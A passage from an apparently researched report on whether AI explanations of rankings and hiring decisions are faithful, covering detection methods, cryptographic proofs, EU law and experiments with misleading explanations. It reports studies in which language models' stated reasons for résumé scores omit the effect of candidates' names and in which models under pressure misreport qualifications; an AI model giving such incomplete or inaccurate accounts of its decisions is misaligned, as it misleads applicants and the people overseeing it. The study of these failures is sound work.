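The bars denote the length of a list of numbers. Suppose a hiring model's true attributions are 4 for experience and 3 for gender, and the company reports 4 and 0. With the usual definition of length, the true list has length √(4² + 3²) = 5 and the difference has length 3, so explanation fidelity is 0.4. Decision fidelity could still be perfect if experience alone predicts the decision. The formula can also be too strict. If the company reported 8 and 6, explanation fidelity would be 0, even though the ratio between the two attributions would be correct.

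An outsider with enough examples can estimate decision fidelity. She can't calculate explanation fidelity because she doesn't have the true attributions, so she has to look for signs of deception in the explanations she receives. Schneider and colleagues prove that some deception leaves no such signs. For example, if a system always swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and gives matching explanations, only someone who knows what a cat is can tell. But a company can't hide its use of a feature from someone who finds an incoherent pair, in effect two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions.

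They also tested statistical detection on two text classifiers, one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative and one that sorted scientific abstracts into seven fields. They altered the word attributions, either by removing some words from the explanations or by adding random errors, and trained neural networks to recognize the altered cases. The networks' accuracy rarely exceeded 60% when the changes were slight, compared with 50% for guessing, but it exceeded 90% once the changes passed a certain size.

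Training these detectors requires examples already labelled as honest or deceptive. A second approach needs no such labels. The researchers trained 35 stand-in models to imitate the classifier's decisions, then checked whether the reported explanations differed from the stand-ins' explanations by more than the stand-ins' explanations differed from one another. This method reliably detected even small omissions. A related check, which tried to reproduce the decisions from the explanations, was much worse at detecting omissions. This is consistent with the hiring example, where leaving out gender need not make the decision harder to predict.

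Hiding one major factor is easier to detect than hiding several minor ones, because the comparison squares the differences. Hiding a word with an attribution of 2 adds 4 to the total, while hiding two words with attributions of 1 each adds only 2. Detection became harder when the stand-in models varied in design as well as training data, so it helps to know roughly how the real model works.

The detectors worked under favourable conditions, with numerical attributions for every word in a large collection of texts, whereas a job seeker usually gets a sentence or two of explanation. Schneider and colleagues themselves recommend that the law give auditors access to the model.

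### Choosing among true explanations

Companies may not need to alter anything. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing from settings where their interests conflict. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation, while a bank that has refused someone a loan wants one the customer can't contest.

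Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so a bank explaining a loan decision can choose among many defensible ones. With an ordinary model trained on the German Credit data, they found more than 100 changes for each person, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, that would have reversed the decision. All of these explanations are true of the model, so the bank could mention the income and leave out a change that would suggest discrimination.

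A company that explains its own rankings can choose the explanation method, its settings and even the model. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain them quite differently, even for patients who received the same prediction from both. A bank with two such models could defend either on its accuracy and keep the one with the more convenient explanations. Researchers have also shown that a company could get attribution tools to produce innocuous explanations for a biased model.

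To check whether explanations match a model's decisions, an examiner has to be able to query the model. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing acceptance rates between groups. Le Merrer and Trédan's experiment supports this, because they measured, without using any explanations, how often a hidden feature changed the decision. Bordt and colleagues give the same advice even when the examiner can read the source code and training data, since she would have no correct explanation to compare the company's with.

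Explanations can be useful even to an examiner who can query the model. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they greatly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. However, the paper leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, and an auditor can't assume that a company with opposing interests will give correct ones. An explanation also commits the company to a claim. If a bank tells a customer that her income was the only obstacle and then refuses an otherwise identical application with a higher income, she has evidence that the explanation was wrong.

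How far the argument applies to ranking depends on who reads the explanation. An applicant who wants to challenge her rank has interests opposed to the employer's. A viewer choosing a film and the film service mostly want the same thing, a film she will enjoy, unless the service earns more from some films than others.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested cryptography as a solution, and *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cryptographic system that prevents a company from using one model for the decision and a more presentable one for the explanation.

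The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the company can't later find different weights that match it. When a customer submits her data, she receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces her that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, without revealing the weights.

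LIME's altered copies of the customer's data are random, so a company could look for a set that gave a flattering result. ExpProof prevents this by combining a random number that the company has committed to with one that the customer sends. The company also has to prove that it chose LIME's surrogate correctly. Repeating the full calculation inside the proof would be slow, so the company instead supplies a lower bound on the value that any surrogate could achieve in LIME's formula, where smaller is better. The proof then establishes that

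value for the company's surrogate − lower bound ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If this holds, no other surrogate could be better by more than ε.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six decision trees, using data with 14 to 23 features. For the neural networks, a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, and the proofs were no larger than 13 KB. They also tested BorderLIME, which finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This avoids an empty explanation when all the altered copies would get the same decision, but it raised the average proving time from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

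A job board would need about 23 minutes at the lower figure to prove 20 explanations one after another, even with a model this small. That is far too slow for a results page, but acceptable if a company produces a proof only when a rejected applicant asks for one.

ExpProof would stop the bouncer from inventing a new rule for each guest, because every explanation has to come from the same committed model. But the proof covers only the calculation, and a correctly calculated explanation can still be unfaithful. LIME's surrogate may fit the model poorly around a particular customer. Or it may be accurate but explain a candidate's score when she wanted to know the reason for her rank, as with the three candidates who all had degrees. The company may also have chosen LIME and its settings because they give convenient explanations.

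Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't help if the company has trained the model itself to produce harmless explanations for biased decisions. They say preventing this requires a proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, the type of model behind FIRE's hotel recommendations. The proofs show that the model results from running a stated training procedure on a dataset the company knows, without revealing the dataset. The data could still be biased, and an honest training procedure would then reproduce the bias.

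Other recent work extends the proofs to larger models or different questions. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) covers a large language model, with proofs whose size doesn't grow with the model, but it verifies the model's output, not an explanation of that output. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves how much individual training examples are worth, which doesn't explain a decision either.

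None of these systems proves why one person ranked above another. To do that, a company would have to prove both applicants' scores and commit to all the inputs, including any the applicants didn't supply, such as predicted clicks or an employer's bid. The proof would also have to cover re-ranking, which can reverse the order of two applicants even when their scores were calculated correctly.

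## Language models that score résumés and then justify the score

ExpProof stops a company from deciding with one model and explaining with another. When a recruiter asks a language model for a score and then for its reasons, one model writes both, but they are separate pieces of text, and the reasons can still omit whatever influenced the score. Indeed's messages are a different case, because a GPT model explains matches that another system made.

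### Reasons written after the verdict and before it

When a recruiter's prompt asks for a score first, the model writes its reasons by continuing a text that already includes the score, say a 7. It can reuse some of the internal values that led to the 7, but nothing makes it report them. If the recruiter changed the 7 to a 4 and asked for the reasons again, the model might well justify the 4 from the same résumé.

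Training doesn't ensure that a language model's justification gives the real reasons for its score. Developers train these models first to predict human writing and then to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Graders can't see what affected the score and would probably mark down a justification that cited the applicant's race, so training discourages that justification whether or not it is true.

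When a language model scores a résumé and then explains the score, the explanation can't have contributed to the score, although it may correctly describe what did. If the model writes its reasoning first, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning, it generates the score partly from that text, so the reasoning can change the score.

An experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suggests that it does. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash résumés under different names, along with a description of Meta as the employer. When the models answered only yes or no, they recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates. When they wrote their reasons first, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of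 candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the newer Claude in that last test, because the newer one rejected nearly everyone.)

Writing the reasons first can therefore change a decision, but the return of the gap suggests that the reasons don't include everything that influenced it.

### Names that changed decisions but not reasons

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a plain prompt, these instructions kept the gaps between groups near zero. Adding realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, which consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from the description of Meta's culture made little difference.

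The researchers then checked the reasons given by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for mentions of race or gender, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name, but its reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

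If the model's answers vary between runs, some of those 63 decisions would have changed anyway, and in those cases there was nothing to disclose. But chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap, so many of the reasons must have left out something that mattered.

Evidence from inside the models also indicates that they used race and gender in deciding. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial texts to find the internal values that differ when a model processes text about Black versus White people, and about men versus women. When they held these values at a neutral midpoint while the model evaluated résumés, the gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The same change reduced the gaps when the résumés had no names and signalled race only through an alumni group, at Howard or Morehouse for Black candidates and Georgetown or Emory for White ones. However, the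 researchers could make these changes only in open models, while the stated reasons they searched came from commercial ones.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same collection of résumés to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A language model proposed factors that might affect the decision, based on 30 sample applications. For each factor, the researchers generated two versions of every application, one emphasizing it and one removing it. They counted a factor as hidden if it significantly changed decisions and the tested model's reasons cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

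The researchers found hidden effects of gender and race of 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, again favouring women and Black candidates. But the models did sometimes mention these factors. The hiring results include 23 combinations of model and test with a hidden effect, and another 23 that the researchers excluded because the reasons cited the factor too often. Citing a factor didn't necessarily mean admitting its influence, since "Her gender is not a factor" counted as citing gender. About a third of the hidden effects across hiring and two other tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so the evidence for those effects is weak.

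In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing his debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. A loan officer who read only one of these justifications would have no reason to doubt it.

### How a name can work through ordinary reasons

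In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a candidate's name affects a model's decision when the model writes its reasons first. Using the prompts from Karvonen and Marks, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight résumés for which its answers varied from run to run, averaging 46% yes. They gave each résumé four names, typical of Black or White men or women, and generated 500 reasoning texts for each version, or 16,000 in all.

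To find out which sentences affected the decision, they restarted the model once from every sentence in every text and recorded the new answer. They also grouped similar sentences into clusters, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster is

effect = average of [P(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | text before the sentence)]

One restart says little about one sentence, but the average over a cluster is much more stable.

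| Sentence in the model's reasoning | Change in the chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| The question is whether to interview the candidate | +1.2 to +7.5 points, in all eight résumés |
| He has managed teams, projects and budgets | +3.6 points, in one résumé |
| He may be too senior | −2.7 points, in one résumé |
| He is bilingual in English and Spanish | −5.9 points, in one résumé |

The sentence that helped candidates most restates the task rather than describing the candidate. Macar and colleagues suggest that it lowers the standard by making clear that the decision is about an interview, not a job. Some sentences had the opposite effect from what a reader would expect. "So maybe he's overqualified" sounds like an objection, but it slightly raised the chance of an interview in four résumés. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of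 its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

The researchers then compared Black women with White men, the two groups whose results differed most. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect.

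Suppose the sentence about whether to interview raises the chance of a yes by 5 percentage points, and appears in 60% of the texts for one name and 50% for another. It would then add 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points to the gap between the two names. Several such differences could add up to a noticeable bias, even though none of the sentences would mention race or gender.

The 77.5% figure may be too high. It comes from a regression based on which clusters appeared in each text, and doesn't use the restarts. If the clusters include concluding sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no", the regression would attribute the decision to sentences that only state it. The result was also statistically significant for just five of the eight résumés, all of which the researchers chose because the model was undecided about them.

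Macar and colleagues remark that models virtually never mention such biases in their reasoning, but they are describing earlier research, including that of Karvonen and Marks, not a count from their own texts. They propose an explanation for the omission, which they call "nudged reasoning". On this account, a candidate's name slightly changes which facts the model brings up and how it presents them, and the decision follows from the resulting text, so the model doesn't first pick her because of her name and then justify the choice afterward.

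A second experiment supports this. Another model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. The researchers copied part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

If names affect hiring decisions in the same way, the explanation may contain no false sentences. Every reason could be true of the candidate and could have influenced the decision, but the explanation would still leave out why those reasons came up. A recruiter could discover this only by comparing many texts for the same résumé under different names.

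### Why some audits find no bias against a name

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no name bias in four newer models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote a basic résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and made 14 variations of each by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference to the scores overall. In another test, with names typical of five ethnic groups in the United States, Nemotron's scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three models showed no significant differences.

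The choice of model explains part of the disagreement with earlier studies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant racial gap in either this study or Roy and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so they didn't test the quality of explanations.

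The prompts differed too. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description, whereas Roy and colleagues supplied one with explicit requirements. Clear requirements may reduce a name's influence on the decision. Scores can also differ widely in single cases even when there is no average effect. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.

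### When the decision, the checklist and the reasons disagree

A model's reasons can be wrong even when names have no effect. Roy and colleagues asked the four models to judge the same résumés in several ways, including a yes-or-no decision, a score from 0 to 100 and a checklist of qualifications. The results didn't always agree.

The checklist seems the most useful explanation for an applicant if it is accurate, because it covers each qualification separately. When the researchers removed the evidence for required qualifications, MiniMax-M3's checklist reflected the removal in only 26% of cases, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A company that showed applicants the MiniMax checklist would often credit them with skills their résumés didn't mention.

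The scores were more sensitive, but they didn't always match the decisions. For a backend software engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. The model shortlisted every version every time, so the applicant would have learned little about the decision from an accurate account of the score. The researchers also looked for the cutoff score that best reproduced each model's decisions. With shortlisted and rejected résumés weighted equally, that cutoff matched 98.7% of Nemotron's decisions but only 78.4% of DeepSeek's.

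When the models compared two résumés, the order also affected their choices. All four picked the stronger candidate more often when her résumé came second, and DeepSeek and Nemotron picked her less than half the time when it came first. If reversing the order would have changed a model's choice, "She has more relevant experience" is a poor explanation of that choice.

In a separate part of the audit, Roy and colleagues had models screen résumés normally, then again under improper pressure to change the decision. They checked the second justification for problems that were not in the first. For example, a model might mark a requirement as met when it wasn't, or cite evidence that contradicted its own decision.

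| Model | New problems when the decision stayed the same | New problems when the decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 491 | 42 of 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 606 | 24 of 24 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 of 392 | 19 of 19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 of 609 | 8 of 8 |
| All four | 8 of 2,098 (0.4%) | 93 of 93 (100%) |

The 100% figure is less surprising than it looks because the résumé and the requirements were the same both times. A model that reversed a correct decision therefore had to misreport the qualifications or contradict them. The 0.4% figure is more informative because it shows that a correct decision can come with new errors in its justification. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary screening, since the researchers counted only problems absent from the first justification.

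They also measured only whether the decision, the assessment and the reasons agree with one another and with the résumé, which an observer can check. They state that this doesn't establish whether the reasons reflect the model's internal computation. The reasons that Karvonen and Marks collected could pass such a check, because a justification can agree with both the résumé and the decision while omitting the effect of the candidate's name.

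### Recovering the weights behind the scores

Researchers can estimate what moves a model's scores without relying on its explanations. They vary the attributes of a résumé independently, have the model score every version, and fit a regression:

score = b₀ + b₁ × (less experience than required) + b₂ × (different skills) + … + error

Each attribute is 1 if the résumé has it and 0 if not, and each coefficient b is the average change in the score that the attribute causes. The researchers can then check whether the model's stated reasons include the attributes with the largest coefficients. Varying the attributes at random is enough, but testing every combination gives more precise estimates.

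In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, built 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers from attributes found on the site. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a 10-point scale. A regression accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so Gemini behaved almost as if it were adding up points.

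The table shows how the score changed, on average, from that of a strong candidate who met all the requirements.

| Difference from the strong candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
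| Similar but not matching skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | Less than 0.01, not significant |

Suppose a freelancer loses 1.2 points for being new to the platform and 0.3 for having similar but not matching skills, 1.5 in total. If the model's explanation attributes the loss to her skills, it cites a real factor that accounts for only a fifth of the loss. She might spend months learning a new programming tool, when completing one project on the platform would have halved the larger penalty.

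Gemini wrote a short explanation with each score, so the explanations could be compared systematically with the weights. Hoffmann and colleagues don't do this in their main analysis, but they quote a few explanations to help interpret the weights. For example, Gemini described working hours as negotiable, which fits the small penalty for wanting part-time work. It also described a low daily rate as a possible sign of inexperience, which would explain why freelancers with low rates lost points. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how often an explanation named the attribute that lowered a freelancer's score the most. Checking this could be simple. In their audit of JobMatchAI, Vyas and colleagues only had to search each explanation for the top factor.

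The weights are averages, but an explanation concerns one person. A lack of experience lowered the scores of men with Arabic-sounding names by 0.07 points less than those of men with European names, even though the names had almost no effect on average. The difference is only about 3% of the penalty, but the explanation "too little experience" would conceal a difference of any size. The model also gave more weight to skills and sociodemographic characteristics when it ranked profiles side by side, so an explanation that matched the weights for scores might misstate the reasons for a ranking.

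Roy and colleagues also estimated weights, and found that models could treat equally mandatory requirements very differently. The table shows how a backend engineer's score, out of 100, changed when the résumé lost one required qualification.

| Qualification removed | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web interfaces (REST APIs) | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
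| Automated testing | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Databases and SQL | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |

For DeepSeek, lacking testing experience has a slightly positive estimated effect on an applicant's score. An applicant might still read that it lowered her score, which sounds reasonable because the job requires testing experience. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the true effect could be zero, but even then the explanation would be wrong.

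Varying attributes independently ignores how they affect one another in real careers. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, accounts for these effects in its simulated CV screening, which assumes that gender influences an applicant's rating only indirectly, through factors such as education and work experience. A study that changed only the name would miss this influence, and so would an explanation that cited only the applicant's experience.

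### What European law gives a rejected applicant

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A job applicant can then ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

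Applicants may not be able to use this right yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on remedies, not with those duties, so its date appears to stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the chapter with the postponed duties. An employer could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, and a court may have to settle the question.

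Applicants may already have a similar right under the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

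Neither Article 86 nor the ruling mentions faithfulness or requires a company to test its explanations. The ruling comes closer to requiring faithfulness, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision does not describe a procedure "actually applied". Under Article 86, an applicant could argue that an explanation whose main elements are false is not meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how to check this. A company that forwarded a language model's self-explanation without testing it would not know whether the explanation met either standard.

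The court also suggested an explanation that a company can test: telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For a résumé, an employer could add the missing SQL experience, run the model again several times and report whether the decision changed. The result of this counterfactual test would be true of the model even if the reasons the model gave were not. The employer could still choose which changes to report, as Bordt and colleagues warned about banks.

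The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so an employer may avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice. That defence depends on how much the recruiter relies on the AI's advice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require full automation, so it could also protect applicants whose recruiters weigh the score for themselves.

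A full explanation of why an applicant ranked fortieth would include information about the 39 people above her, which is a further obstacle to getting one. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court said a company that objects to disclosing trade secrets or other people's data must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

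## Experiments on people who were shown misleading explanations

A right to an explanation helps a rejected applicant only if she can use the explanation to judge the decision. If a false explanation makes her trust a bad decision, she may be better off without one. Researchers have tested the effects of misleading explanations by knowingly giving them to people and recording what those people then believed or did.

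### A biased model explained without race or gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) used the example of bail. American judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and a model can help by predicting whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime. The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

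The researchers then built a model that the students would dislike, which used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They wrote it as a list of if-then rules so that people could read the model itself. They fitted three surrogate models, also lists of rules, to imitate its predictions. The fitting program looked for short lists that agreed with the model, and the researchers could set it to forbid some features or favor others.

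Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
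| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The third explanation agreed with the model in 98.2% of test cases without using any of the four features in the way the model did. This is possible because other features carry some of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case where two features always have equal values. If the model checks whether the second feature is at least 0 and the explanation checks whether the first is, the explanation has perfect fidelity but is wrong about which feature the model uses.

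Each group had only about ten students. The percentages are consistent with one student in 11 for the model itself and eight in nine for the third explanation. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments, so the effect is almost certainly real. Its size is much less certain, because with eight out of nine, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The difference between 70% and 88% is roughly one student, which is too small to show that adding the wanted features increased trust.

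The design also favoured a large effect. The students had told the researchers what they would object to, and the researchers built the explanations around their answers. A company would have to guess these objections, though it could easily guess race and gender. The experiment compares a misleading explanation only with full disclosure, because no group saw the model's predictions without an explanation. The students also knew that nobody would deploy the model.

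Lakkaraju and Bastani told the students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw the first or third explanation trusted the model anyway, which suggests that a general warning, like the "may include" in TikTok's announcement, does little to prevent misplaced trust.

Letting people ask questions about the model may work better. Six students who had not taken part in the main experiment explored the model with an interactive tool, which could show, for example, how predictions differed by race. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the tool could help only because its answers were accurate.

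### Wrong about the model or wrong about the world

Suppose a job board shows a user the message "Recommended because you know Excel." If she has never opened Excel, she will notice that the message is wrong about her. If she knows Excel but the job came first because of the employer's bid, the message is wrong about the model, and nothing in her experience contradicts it. The law students who saw the third explanation were in the same position as this second user, because every rule they read was a reasonable way to assess a defendant but the model used other rules.

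*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent experiment on deceptive explanations, which tested the first kind of error. In it, 1,192 Americans each judged 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. About half of them saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE." The others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

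A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. If the effects are additive, the verdict accounts for about 70% of the total shift for both true and false headlines.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This unplanned comparison is harder to interpret, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by at most one point but down by three. Deceptive feedback would therefore cause larger changes even if its text were no more persuasive.

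The trivia questions also had a flaw. One published example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that flight recorders are bright orange as deceptive, though flight recorders are orange. The figures above come from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

In one respect, GPT-3's role in this experiment closely resembles that of a separate explanation module. Danry and colleagues chose the verdict first and then prompted GPT-3 to complete "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because", so the text justified a decision that GPT-3 had not made. The results show that people respond to such text, but not whether they can tell that a reason played no part in a decision, because the researchers asked about the headlines and not about the AI system.

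Errors about a model should be harder to detect than errors about the news, because even a well-informed reader has no outside facts to check them against. A false reason for believing a headline leaves the reader with a false belief about the news, while a false reason for a good film recommendation may do her no harm until she tries to use it, for instance by changing her settings to get better recommendations.

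### Judging a book by its explanation

Experiments on recommenders can separate persuasion from informed choice by asking for two ratings. Bilgic and Mooney introduced this method in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005). People rated a recommended book from the explanation alone, then rated it again after learning more about it. Reading whole books would have taken too long, so the second rating relied on a fuller description. The measure is

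error = rating from the explanation − rating after learning more

A positive average means the explanation led people to overrate the books. An average of zero doesn't show that the explanation was accurate, because overrating one book by two points and underrating another by two cancel out. The two ratings also need to rise and fall together.

Bilgic and Mooney compared three ways of explaining a book recommendation. The first was a chart of how readers with similar tastes had rated the book, the second was a list of words from the book's description that matched the user's interests, and the third was a list of the books in the user's history that had most influenced the recommendation. The chart led people to overestimate how much they would like the books, while the other two explanations helped them judge more accurately. The chart could mislead people in this way even if it reported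 other readers' ratings correctly.

In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) showed 237 people music recommendations with explanations such as "X, Y and 2 friends like this". They looked separately at how likely people were to check out an artist and how they rated the artist after listening. The explanations somewhat influenced how likely people were to check out an artist, but people's interest before listening correlated only weakly with their ratings afterwards.

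Indeed's A/B test counted the applications people started, which corresponds to the first of these decisions. A company that wants to know whether its messages help people would also need to ask them about the job after they have had an interview or read the full advert.

Neither experiment measures faithfulness. A list of matching words could help someone judge a book, and could get a perfect score under the two-rating method, even if the ranker had never received the description.

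### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation may increase trust even if it has no content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment at a library copy machine. When a stranger asked to go first without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When she added "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, 93% agreed, nearly as many as the 94% who agreed when she said she was in a rush. The empty reason had this effect only for small favours.

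Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned that the app used the details to calculate her calorie needs and body mass index, and saw how certain its advice was. The app recommended a salad for lunch, though the instructions said that the mother disliked salad.

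| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations produced almost as much trust as the detailed ones, and slightly more people felt that they understood the app. The researchers did not test the answers statistically, and with ten people per group, only the largest differences mean much. The difference on the salad, 0 versus 4, could be chance (p is about 0.09). All the participants had a background in IT.

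One of the empty explanations told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason it gives is empty, but it also promises the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them, rather than the fact that the sentence had the form of an explanation.

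Eiband and colleagues simulated the recommender's advice instead of building a recommender, so even the detailed, "real" explanations described calculations that no algorithm had performed. The experiment is therefore also a small test of explanations that are wrong about the model. The 20 people who saw an explanation could not have discovered this from the screen, and 19 of them said they trusted the algorithm.

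### When the reader can't check the reason

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) studied an unreliable system whose predictions people can hardly assess for themselves. The 162 participants first gave their own prediction and then saw the system's. Those who also saw explanations, which could be misleading because the system was often wrong, switched to the system's prediction significantly more often. Rankings are similarly hard to assess, because a job seeker who can judge whether a job suits her still can't judge whether it suits her better than thousands of others she never sees.

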